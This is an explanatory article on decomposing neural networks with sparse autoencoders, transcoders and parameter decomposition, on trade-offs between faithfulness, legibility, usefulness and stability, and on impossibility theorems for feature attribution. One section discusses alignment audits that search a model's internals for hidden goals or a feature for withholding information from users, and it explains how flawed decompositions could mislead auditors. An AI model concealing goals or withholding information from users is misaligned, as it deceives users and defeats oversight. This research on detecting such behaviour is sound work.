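# Is there one best way to decompose a neural network? Trade-offs between faithfulness, legibility, usefulness and stability

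## What is a decomposition of a neural network, and what is it for?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them step by step until the network does its task well. The developers of a large language model can therefore print every weight and still not know how the model reaches an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the work as reverse engineering in three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

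A decomposition describes a network's activations or weights as a set of simpler parts. Producing it is the first step, and any fault in it carries over into the later steps. Sharkey and colleagues report broad agreement that how to split a network correctly remains a central open problem. They add that researchers lack a satisfying formal definition of the parts they are looking for.

### Activations and superposition

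A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In Pythia-410M, one of the small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the activation passed from layer to layer has 1,024 numbers. Geometrically, an activation is an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a part that a decomposition proposes, usually a direction in this space that stands for some property of the input, such as the text being in French.

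The obvious parts to try first are the neurons, the network's own single units, each of which contributes one number. Researchers did try them, and found that many neurons are active on several things that have nothing to do with one another. (Whether this rules neurons out is in dispute again, since Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many features from a newer tool line up with single neurons.)

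The standard explanation for these mixed neurons is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, because an active feature also looks like a faint trace of its neighbours, but this does little harm if features are rarely active together. Larger spaces can fit many more features with little overlap. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular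 ones grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the toy result carries over to large models.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of a network that stores a colour in two numbers. Red is the arrow (1, 0), green is (−½, √3/2) and blue is (−½, −√3/2), all of length one and at equal angles. A dark red, with one third of red and nothing else, becomes the point (⅓, 0). A salmon colour with full red and two thirds each of green and blue becomes the same point, because equal amounts of all three arrows cancel out. If at most two of the three may be present at once, no point can come from more than one mixture, but the network can no longer store salmon or white.

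### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to recover such recipes from the activations alone, with no list of features to start from. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for each candidate feature:

h = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of weights with one row per feature, b_enc is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The result h is much longer than x, and most of its entries should be zero. The decoder then adds up the active features, each in proportion to its strength:

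x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and together they make up the dictionary. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features on one small model, aiming for an average of 80 or 160 active features per token. This average is called L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser description.

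Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

||x − x̂||² + λ||h||₁

The first term is the squared length of the difference between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂. In the second, ||h||₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the feature strengths, and λ is a number the researcher picks to set how much reconstruction error to accept for a smaller sum. Cunningham and colleagues also kept every feature vector at a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty just by making the strengths smaller and the vectors longer.

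In this example, the three colour arrows are the dictionary, the activation is x = (−0.4, 0.69), λ is 0.1, there are no offsets, and the encoder uses the same arrows as the decoder. The dot product of x with each arrow is −0.4 for red, 0.8 for green and −0.4 for blue. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so h = (0, 0.8, 0). The decoder then multiplies the green arrow by 0.8, which rebuilds x exactly from one feature, at a loss of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The strengths (0.5, 1.3, 0.5) would also rebuild x exactly, because the extra 0.5 of each arrow cancels out, but their loss would be 0.23. The penalty therefore steers training towards using fewer features.

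The penalty also shrinks feature strengths. If the green strength falls from 0.8 to 0.75, the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.0025, but the penalty drops to 0.075 and the total to 0.0775. This slightly unfaithful answer therefore has a lower loss than the exact one-feature answer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, list this shrinkage among the differences between SAE designs. Some newer designs don't penalize the sum of strengths. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and are trained with a penalty on the number of active features.

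The loss contains a reconstruction error and a term that favours few active features. Neither measures whether a person can understand the features, but researchers hope that features which satisfy both will be understandable.

### Transcoders and parameter decomposition

SAEs describe what a network has computed at one point. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops transcoders, which have the same encoder-decoder structure but learn to reproduce the output of an MLP sublayer, one of the network's processing blocks, from its input. A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for one step of the computation, so researchers can use it to trace how a feature in one layer feeds a feature in a later one.

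Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weights of a small language model (67 million parameters) into simple components that add up to the original weights. They trained the components so that only a few matter on any given input, and so that removing any combination of the others leaves the output nearly unchanged, even when an adversary picks the most damaging combination.

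There are further designs, including natural language autoencoders, which use a passage of prose as the middle step between an activation and its reconstruction.

### Four goals and how to measure them

Faithfulness is how accurately a description reflects what the network computes. For an SAE the usual quick measure is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ||x − x̂||²) / (average of ||x − x̄||²)

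where x̄ is the mean activation over the dataset. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. A more demanding test puts the reconstruction back into the running model and records how much worse it gets at predicting the next token. The two can disagree. When He and colleagues compared SAEs with different L0 targets, the fraction of variance explained hardly moved, but the SAEs with more active features generally did better at preserving the model's predictions. Small errors in an activation can evidently matter a good deal further on. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case where researchers inserted a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, and its predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

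Legibility is how well a person, or a language model standing in for one, can understand the parts. The common measure is the automated interpretability score. A language model reads passages where a feature is active, writes a short description of the feature, and uses that description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features that Cunningham and colleagues list from an early layer, one about the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict its activity. Researchers often use L0, the number of active features, as an easier-to-compute substitute for legibility, on the theory that activations described with fewer features are easier to understand. Sharkey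 and colleagues warn that this fails when sparsity is pushed far enough.

Usefulness is how much a tool improves performance on some task outside interpretability. A common task is steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. He et al. looked for features connected with refusing requests, used them to steer the model towards refusal, and scored each reply 1 if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" and 0 otherwise. This score is easy to compute but rather crude, since a reply that apologises and then helps would count as a refusal.

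Stability is how consistently a method returns the same parts when the random seed, data or settings change. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained many SAEs that differed only in the seed, which sets their random starting weights. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). A feature's stability is the share of the other SAEs in which it recurs.

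### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Faithfulness and legibility are the easiest of these goals to confuse, because a clear explanation tends to feel true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). The paper's example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, even worse than one nobody believes. Plausibility is close to legibility but not the same, since a reader can understand a description and still doubt it.

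Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge which explanations are faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Nor is an explanation's usefulness evidence that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

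Experiments on a network's internals can mislead in a similar way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample, due to Makelov and others, in which an edit along one direction changes a model's answer just as it would if that direction carried the concept. But the direction combines two components, one that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output and another that affects the output but is normally dormant. The edit controls the answer through a pathway that the unedited model never uses, so its success is misleading evidence about how the model normally works.

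Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg think it makes more sense to ask how faithful a method is, and on which models and inputs, than to ask only whether it is faithful.

### Why the goals can come apart

The simplest case is the identity map, which offers a copy of each activation as its explanation. Its fraction of variance explained is 1, the model's predictions do not change, and it comes out the same on every run, but it explains nothing because the copied numbers are as hard to read as the originals. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, includes a similar baseline, principal component analysis, which rewrites activations along their directions of greatest variation. It reconstructs them perfectly, but with an L0 roughly equal to the full length of the activation. At the other extreme, someone could write a list of features by hand, such as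 "contains a French word", and compute them from the text without using the network. Those features would be legible and stable, but would reveal nothing about what the network does. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who use a slightly different list of goals, write that these goals "can agree, but their definitions do not imply agreement". A good score on one goal is therefore not enough to infer a good score on the rest, though this does not prove that a method must give up one goal to get another.

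### What an auditor needs from a decomposition

An alignment audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviours or goals. Some of an auditor's tools are black-box, using only the model's inputs and outputs. Decompositions are white-box tools, which use its internals. They appeal to auditors because a model's activations might reveal a problem even if the model behaves well in every conversation the auditor thinks to try.

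Suppose an auditor finds an SAE feature labelled "withholding information from the user" that is active on some of the model's replies. If the SAE's designers worked mainly for legibility, the label may fit the example passages but have little to do with how the model produces those replies. If they worked only for faithfulness, the dictionary may contain the evidence in a form nobody can recognise. If the SAE has low stability, a second auditor who trains a new one may not find the feature. Good steering results show that the feature can change the model's behaviour, but not that it does so when nobody intervenes. Unlike a researcher with a benchmark, the auditor usually has no known answers to check for these mistakes.

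Failing to find a feature is also hard to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a specialised feature can absorb part of what a broader one should carry, so a feature that stays at zero does not prove that the information is missing from the activation. The dictionary may also lack the right feature. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and others, who found that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. An auditor with only a general-text SAE could search the whole dictionary, find no refusal feature, and wrongly conclude that the model did not represent refusal.

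## How can decompositions be compared when there are several goals?

An auditor can easily choose between an SAE trained on general text and one trained on chats if one is at least as good on every goal and better on some. More often, each SAE is better on some goals, and the auditor has to decide how much of one goal to give up for another. Multi-objective optimization, the mathematics of such choices, comes from engineering and management but applies to decompositions with little change.

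### Dominance and the Pareto front

Let X be the set of available tools, and let z₁(x), …, z_m(x) be the scores of tool x on m goals, where higher is better. Tool x dominates tool y if

z_i(x) ≥ z_i(y) for every goal i, and z_j(x) > z_j(y) for at least one goal j.

The Pareto front is the set of tools in X that no other tool in X dominates. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) gives an equivalent definition and also defines the ideal point, which combines the best scores that any option reaches on each goal taken separately. If one tool reached the ideal point, the goals would not conflict within X.

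The scores below are invented and do not describe real tools.

| Tool | Faithfulness | Legibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

C dominates E because it ties with E on legibility and is better on the other two goals. None of the remaining four dominates another, so A, B, C and D form the Pareto front. The ideal point is 0.9 on every goal, and no tool comes close to it.

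Whether E is on the front depends on which tools and goals are on the list. E would be on the front if C were removed, or if the auditor added stability as a fourth goal and E did better on it than C. But rescaling a score, for instance by squaring every legibility score, makes no difference, because the tools stay in the same order and dominance depends only on order. People can therefore agree that E is dominated without agreeing on what a point of legibility is worth.

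### Weighted sums and the tools they miss

Choosing among the four tools on the front requires another rule. The most familiar is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights, B scores highest at 0.57. With a weight of 0.6 on faithfulness and 0.2 on each of the other goals, A scores highest at 0.68. If usefulness gets the 0.6 instead, D scores highest, also at 0.68.

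C never has the highest weighted total. If the weights add up to 1, its total is always 0.5, because it scores 0.5 on every goal. A and B average 0.55 on every goal, so their totals also average 0.55, and at least one of them must beat C. C lies where the front curves inward. An auditor who wanted no score below 0.5 would have to choose C, but could not express that requirement with any set of weights.

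Ceyhan calls such points unsupported. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), a paper on engineering design, states that they cannot occur if the attainable scores, together with all worse ones, form a convex set, meaning one without dents. The scores of a short list of separate tools may not meet this condition. If the whole front curves inwards, weighted sums find only its two ends, as the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) points out.

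The usual SAE training loss is itself a weighted sum, with λ as the weight, so a researcher who trains many SAEs with different values of λ could miss a compromise that lies in a dent in the front. TopK SAEs instead minimise the error within a fixed limit, and varying such a limit can in principle reach every point on the front.

Weights are also hard to interpret, because their effect depends on the scale of each score. If the fraction of variance explained ranges from 0.90 to 0.95 across a group of SAEs, while their automated interpretability scores range from 0.1 to 0.6, then equal weights would make the ranking depend almost entirely on legibility.

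### Harmonic means, thresholds and strict priority

The harmonic mean of three scores is 3 / (1/z₁ + 1/z₂ + 1/z₃), and one very low score pulls it down sharply. In the invented example, C now ranks first with 0.50, followed by D and E at 0.43, B at 0.39 and A at 0.37. AxBench, a benchmark for steering, uses the harmonic mean (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026). A language model rates each steered reply 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the target concept. A reply that scores 2 on the first two but 0 on the concept gets 0 overall, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33.

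Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, argue for using the harmonic mean to evaluate concept bottleneck models. These image classifiers first predict named concepts, such as an orange belly, and then classify the image from those concepts. The proposed measure is the harmonic mean of the share of concepts left inactive, the share of active concepts that are correct, and classification accuracy. On a dataset of birds, one model classified 83% of images correctly, but only 15% of its active concepts were correct, and it scored 0.33. Another model, with 78% accuracy and 54% of its active concepts correct, scored 0.72.

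They also asked 50 people to judge, from the active concepts alone, whether a model had classified an image correctly. People's average confidence in a model correlated with the harmonic mean at 0.97 and with the ordinary average at 0.91. But the geometric mean, which penalises low scores less, also reached 0.97, so the study supports penalising imbalance more than it supports using the harmonic mean specifically. The study also measured people's confidence, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

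Panousis and Marcos object to relying on Pareto fronts because a model can look good on a plot of accuracy against sparsity while its concepts are mostly wrong. This is a fair criticism of the plot, but adding correctness as a third goal would make the failure visible. Even then, a model with no correct concepts could stay on the front through its accuracy alone. Harmonic means have a different weakness, since they make no sense for negative scores and automated interpretability scores can be negative.

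A threshold rule sets a minimum on one goal and maximises another. If the auditor requires legibility of at least 0.5 and maximises faithfulness, the rule selects C. If the minimum is 0.6, only B qualifies. If the auditor instead requires faithfulness of at least 0.4 and maximises legibility, C and E tie at 0.5, and the rule could return E, the dominated tool. The version Ceyhan describes avoids this by adding a very small credit for the other goals.

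Strict priority ranks the goals and lets a lower goal count only when tools tie on all the higher ones. Putting faithfulness first selects A, putting legibility first selects B, and putting usefulness first selects D. The rule needs no weights, but a lead of 0.001 on the top goal outweighs any difference on the lower ones. Sometimes people want that. In one of Ceyhan's tests, on assigning couriers to food orders, a user asked a language model system for the lowest possible delivery delay. The system put a weight of 0.8 on delay and found a plan with 288 minutes of delay. When the user asked again, it raised the weight to 0.9 and found a plan with 285 minutes. It switched to strict priority only when the user named the method.

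### Description length as a common currency

Another approach is to measure complexity and faithfulness in the same unit, bits. It comes from the minimum description length principle in statistics, which prefers the model that gives the shortest total message when the message contains the model and then whatever corrections recover the data. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply this to explanations of a network:

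total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections that recover the network's behaviour from it

The first term measures complexity, and the second measures how unfaithful the explanation is. "It is a mathematical function" is a very short explanation, but the corrections would be about as long as a description of the network. A full copy of the network needs no corrections but is no shorter than the original.

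Gauderis and colleagues look for the simplest explanation whose error stays within a limit. Complexity and error are both measured in bits, so one could instead minimise their sum. But researchers have the network itself, rather than noisy data about it, so they can treat the two separately. Under this threshold rule, the user still has to choose the limit and how to measure the error.

Their worked example is a small network that takes 64 input numbers and scores four classes, two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in a diagram of the network counts as 16. Drawn as a single box, the network totals 2,096 bits. A diagram with a shared part, an animal part and a colour part totals 1,824. Removing the colour part's unneeded connection to the shared part reduces the total to 1,744.

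The result depends partly on how many bits we count for each box, wire and weight. The last step removes a wire and eight weights, so it reduces the total whatever those numbers are. But the single box has fewer boxes and wires than the final diagram, and if each box and wire counted for 80 bits, the single box would have the lower total, at 2,288 bits against 2,320.

These figures count only the bits needed to write the diagram down. Gauderis and colleagues also count the bits needed to match its parts to concepts the reader already has, and they accept that this second count is subjective. A shorter diagram is a better explanation only if it saves at least as many bits in the first count as it adds to the second. They show that this condition always holds if the coding scheme gives shorter codes to whatever people find easier to interpret. But writing such a scheme requires knowing what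 people find easier to interpret, which is most of what the second count was supposed to measure.

It is also unclear whether a decomposition should give a short description of the activations, as in SAEs, or of the weights, as in parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the real aim is a short description of the computation, and that the description length of the weights is "merely a proxy measure".

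### Three meanings of "trade-off"

A researcher who reports a trade-off between two goals may mean that no method could do better on both, that no existing method does, or just that two scores moved in opposite directions. These claims need different evidence.

The claim about every possible method needs a proof, and many failed attempts to build a better tool do not provide one. For example, a 10-bit description can take only 1,024 values, so if a network has more distinct activations than that, some of them must share a description, whatever method is used. However, such a proof covers only the goals as it defines them. A theorem about bits would not prove anything about legibility if people can read some long descriptions more easily than short ones, so an impossibility theorem also needs an argument that its definitions match what auditors care about.

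The claim about existing methods describes the current Pareto frontier, so one new tool can make it false. In a 2024 online discussion, Leo Gao, lead author of the paper on the 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4, proposed judging SAEs on reconstruction and explainability, and wrote that progress "looks like pushing this Pareto frontier". Explainability here means that people can state conditions that are both necessary and sufficient for a feature to be active.

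Two papers report such progress. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) introduces skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output. Across three sizes, they improved on SAEs when judged on interpretability and on how much the model's predictions got worse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), also by Gao and colleagues, changes the network instead of the tool. They trained language models with most weights set to zero, then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do each of several simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Setting more weights to zero made a model easier to interpret but less capable, while making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both.

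A method that improves on two goals can do worse on a third. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that weight-sparse training needs much more computing power than ordinary training, and that keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains difficult. If using less computing power counts as a goal, the sparse models do not dominate the ordinary ones.

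The remaining possibility is that the conflict comes from the measures. Researchers can test this by taking a case where they know the right answer and checking whether the measures rank it first. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* does this with artificial activations built from 50 known features, of which about 11 are active at a time. One SAE was given the correct features by hand, and the others learned theirs through training. With L0 limited to 1, the trained SAE reconstructed the activations much better than the correct one, but its features bore almost no relation to the real ones because it had blended features that often occur together. An SAE trained with L0 at 11 recovered all 50 features.

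At low L0, the standard plot of sparsity against reconstruction would therefore rank a wrong dictionary above the correct one. Allowing fewer active features does make reconstruction worse, even in this example, so the post goes a little too far in concluding that there is fundamentally no trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The mistake is to treat L0 as a measure of legibility and reconstruction as a measure of having found the right features. We also don't know whether a real language model has a single correct L0, as the artificial data did by construction.

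Measures can also hide a conflict between goals. A common score for an SAE is the share of the model's predictive performance that it preserves, compared with deleting the activation. Suppose the model's prediction loss is 2 normally, 3 with the SAE in place and 13 with the activation deleted. The SAE then preserves 1 − (3 − 2)/(13 − 2), or 91%, of the performance. That sounds like a small reduction, but a language model whose loss rises from 2 to 3 has become much less capable.

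## Has it been proved that the goals conflict?

No one has proved that the goals conflict for decompositions in general. The closest results are three impossibility theorems about feature attribution, which scores how much each of a model's inputs contributes to its output. A fourth paper deals with SAEs directly, but it proves a guarantee rather than an impossibility. The theorems have short proofs with little to dispute, but it is harder to tell whether their definitions of words like "faithful" and "stable" fit a decomposition.

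In the attribution literature, "feature" means an input to the model, such as a loan applicant's income, rather than a direction in activation space. Calling it an "input" avoids confusion.

### One ranking for many models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives the example of a bank that trains a model to predict loan defaults from features including income and debt-to-income ratio. These two features are strongly correlated, so a model can do well by relying mostly on either. If the bank retrains the model 20 times, changing only the random seed, SHAP (a popular attribution method) may rank income first in about half the models and debt-to-income ratio first in the other half. The reason the bank gives a rejected applicant would then depend on the seed.

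Researchers call a set of models that perform about equally well a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Let φ_j(f) be the importance of input j in model f. A class of models has the Rashomon property if, for any two inputs j and k in the same correlated group, it contains models f and f′ with

φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) and φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′).

Now let j ≻ k mean that a ranking puts j above k. Caraker and colleagues define three requirements:

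- A ranking is faithful to f if j ≻ k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if, for every pair of inputs, either j ≻ k or k ≻ j.

The theorem is that no ranking meets all three requirements if the models have the Rashomon property. The proof uses the models f and f′ from the definition above. A complete ranking must put one of the two inputs, j or k, ahead of the other. If it puts j ahead for f, a stable ranking must also put j ahead for f′. But f′ relies more on k, so a ranking that is faithful to f′ must put k ahead, which is a contradiction. Putting k ahead leads to the same contradiction with f, which relies more on j. The authors also checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

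They go on to calculate how often a stable ranking is wrong. Suppose that j and k are interchangeable in the data and that the training procedure favours neither. A training run is then as likely to produce a model that relies more on j as one that relies more on k. If exact ties never happen, each outcome has probability ½, so a ranking that always puts j first is wrong about half of the models:

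Pr[φ_k(f) > φ_j(f)] = ½.

Always putting k first is no better. If the two inputs tie exactly in some models, a fixed order matches fewer than half of the models, though it also contradicts fewer. In the paper's simplified account of gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, two inputs from a group of five interchangeable ones tie in three models out of five, so a fixed order matches one model in five and contradicts one in five.

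The Rashomon property is easy to satisfy when two inputs, j and k, are interchangeable. If a model relies more on j, swapping the two inputs before they reach it produces a model with the same average error that relies more on k. The property can fail if the inputs are uncorrelated, if training always produces the same model, or if the training procedure has a built-in bias toward one input.

How often the rankings conflict also depends on whether one input really has a larger effect. In simulations with a correlation of 0.5, pairs of models ranked two inputs in opposite orders 50% of the time when the inputs had equal effects, and never when the effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9 and the same difference of 0.2, the rankings conflicted 48% of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another. So it is unclear how far the problem extends beyond inputs that are nearly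 interchangeable, although Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

### Allowing ties

The proposed solution is to give up completeness. The bank would train many models, average each input's importance across them, and report a tie between inputs with equal averages.

This requires changing the definition of "faithful". As written, a faithful ranking must have j ≻ k whenever the model relies more on j, so a tie is unfaithful to both f and f′. Under that definition, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because a stable ranking would need j ≻ k to be faithful to f and k ≻ j to be faithful to f′. Ties only help if "faithful" means that the ranking never reverses the model's order. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker meaning later in the paper, when they count a tie as zero unfaithfulness. The theorem still holds with the weaker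 meaning, and a ranking with ties can then be both faithful and stable.

Averages also rarely come out exactly equal. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, the order of a pair differed between single models 18.7% of the time and between averages over 25 models 3.7% of the time, but the averaging method still ranked all 40 pairs. To get ties in practice, one has to count differences that can't be distinguished from noise as ties. Another method in the same comparison left two inputs unranked if their confidence intervals overlapped. It ranked about 22 of the 40 pairs, with 3.1% disagreement on those.

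However, averaging over 25 models shows what models of that kind tend to learn, which Caraker and colleagues distinguish from what a particular model has learned. For someone debugging a deployed model, they recommend also reporting that model's own scores, with a warning that they are unstable. An auditor is usually in the same position, needing to explain one particular model.

### One explanation for every case

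In *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2022) describe an "impossible trinity" for a single fixed network. They imagine a doctor whose AI system recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive test results, A, B and C. The explanation gives A, B and C weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor asks what the system would recommend without C. The remaining weights add up to 2 units, but the network recommends 3, and the new explanation gives A and B a weight of 1.5 each. Each explanation matches the network's recommendation in its own case, but the doctor can't use either one to predict the recommendation in the other case.

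Removal-based methods work by taking one input, removing parts of it in different combinations, and recording how the output changes. Let f be the network's output as a function of x, where x lists which parts are present. Let G be the class of functions that people can interpret, such as weighted sums, and let g_x be the explanation that a method produces for case x. The three terms then have these meanings:

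- The explanation is interpretable if g_x belongs to G.
- The method is consistent if g_x is the same function for every x.
- The explanation is efficient if it matches the network on its own case, so that g_x(x) = f(x). (The word comes from game theory and has nothing to do with computing time.)

If f is not in G, no method can have all three properties. A consistent method gives the same explanation g for every case. If g is also efficient everywhere, then g(x) = f(x) for every x, which is impossible because g is in G and f is not.

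This argument is only that a function outside a class cannot equal a function inside it, so the conclusion depends on the assumption that f is outside G. It uses no facts about neural networks. Any two of the three properties are easy to satisfy at once. The network itself is consistent and efficient, SHAP is interpretable and efficient, and the weighted sum that best fits the network over all cases is interpretable and consistent.

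A second theorem in the paper says more about the size of the conflict. Suppose a method divides the cases into several regions and gives each region its own explanation g_i. Let ḡ be the average of these explanations. By the triangle inequality, within each region,

distance(f, g_i) + distance(g_i, ḡ) ≥ distance(f, ḡ).

The first distance is the explanation's error and the second measures its inconsistency with the others. If the explanations are weighted sums, then ḡ is also a weighted sum, so it cannot fit the network better than the best single weighted sum does. Adding up the regions gives

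total error + total inconsistency ≥ error of the best single explanation.

A method can therefore have a lower error than the best single explanation only if its explanations differ. In tests on film reviews and images, Zhang and colleagues got lower errors by using several explanations instead of one, and the error kept falling as they added more. But if the network is close to a weighted sum, the right-hand side is close to zero and there is hardly any conflict.

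They also propose truthfulness, a weaker requirement than efficiency. A truthful explanation captures exactly the part of the network that G can express. For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where each x is 1 if a part of the input is present and −1 if it is removed. If G contains only weighted sums, then x₁ + x₂ is truthful, although it differs from f by 1 in every case. If G also contains products of two inputs, f is interpretable and the conflict disappears. The right choice of G depends on what people can understand, which is not a mathematical question.

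### Attributions that cannot answer a question

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can learn about a model from its attribution scores. They study methods that compare an input with a baseline, such as the training data, and that are both complete and linear. "Complete" has a new meaning here, which is that the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline:

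sum of scores = f(x) − average of f over the baseline.

"Linear" means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method, have both properties.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly raising an input would raise a model's output. The model f has one input, currently at 0, and the score is f(0) minus the average of f over a baseline spread evenly between −1 and 1. Both terms are 0 whether f(t) = t or f(t) = −t, so the score is 0 in either case, and the user can't tell from it whether the output would rise or fall.

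To prove the general result, we choose any behaviour we like near the current input, then change the function further away until its baseline average gives the score we want. This works only if some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and if the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the changed functions. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

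Now take any rule that looks at the scores and declares the model "falling" with some probability p. If a rising model and a falling model have the same scores, p is the same for both. The rule is right about the rising model with probability 1 − p and about the falling one with probability p. Let specificity be the rule's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and sensitivity its lowest chance of being right about any falling model. Then

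specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

and a coin flip already achieves 1.

The theorem covers the worst case over all the models in the class, and training might not produce the bad ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They checked whether attribution methods could tell if changing an input would raise or lower the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, such as taking the model's gradient at the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images. The theorem is more worrying because these methods often fail on trained networks too.

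However, a user who knows exactly what to ask can often query the model directly. Suppose the question is whether the output changes at all when an input moves within some range. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, any sizeable change must spread over a stretch of input values. A random query lands in that stretch with at least some probability q, so n queries find the change with probability at least

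1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

A model whose output does not change never causes a false alarm. The paper's example tests whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an image classifier. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes in the pixels, with over 90% sensitivity. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this would not work for a whole image. But the example shows that the impossibility comes from relying on a particular kind of summary, not from the question itself.

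### A guarantee for sparse autoencoders

Despite its title, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do not prove that interpretability must fail. For one fixed network and one SAE, they calculate a limit on how bad the reconstruction can get for activations near a given one. Let H be a box of activations, which allows each number to vary within a range. The SAE is δ-equivalent to the network on H if

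‖h − SAE(h)‖_∞ ≤ δ for every h in H,

where ‖·‖_∞ is the largest error in any single number of the activation. They prove that if their algorithm accepts a value of δ, the bound holds for every activation in the box, including those that nobody has tested. The algorithm computes a region that must contain every possible error and checks whether it fits within δ. This region can be larger than necessary, so the smallest δ that the algorithm accepts may overstate the true error.

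To build a box, they replace words in a sentence with synonyms and record the activations at a later word. They then retrain an SAE with 24,576 features, originally trained on layer 6 of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019), with an extra penalty on the size of the error region. On held-out sentences, the certified bound fell by about 90%. The average number of active features also fell, from 74.4 to 13.9, even though the retraining had no sparsity penalty. Reconstruction of the original sentences got slightly worse.

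Robustness and sparsity improved together in this experiment, but the error on the original sentences rose slightly. Whether this counts as a conflict between sparsity and faithfulness depends on whether faithfulness is measured by that error or by the worst-case error, which fell.

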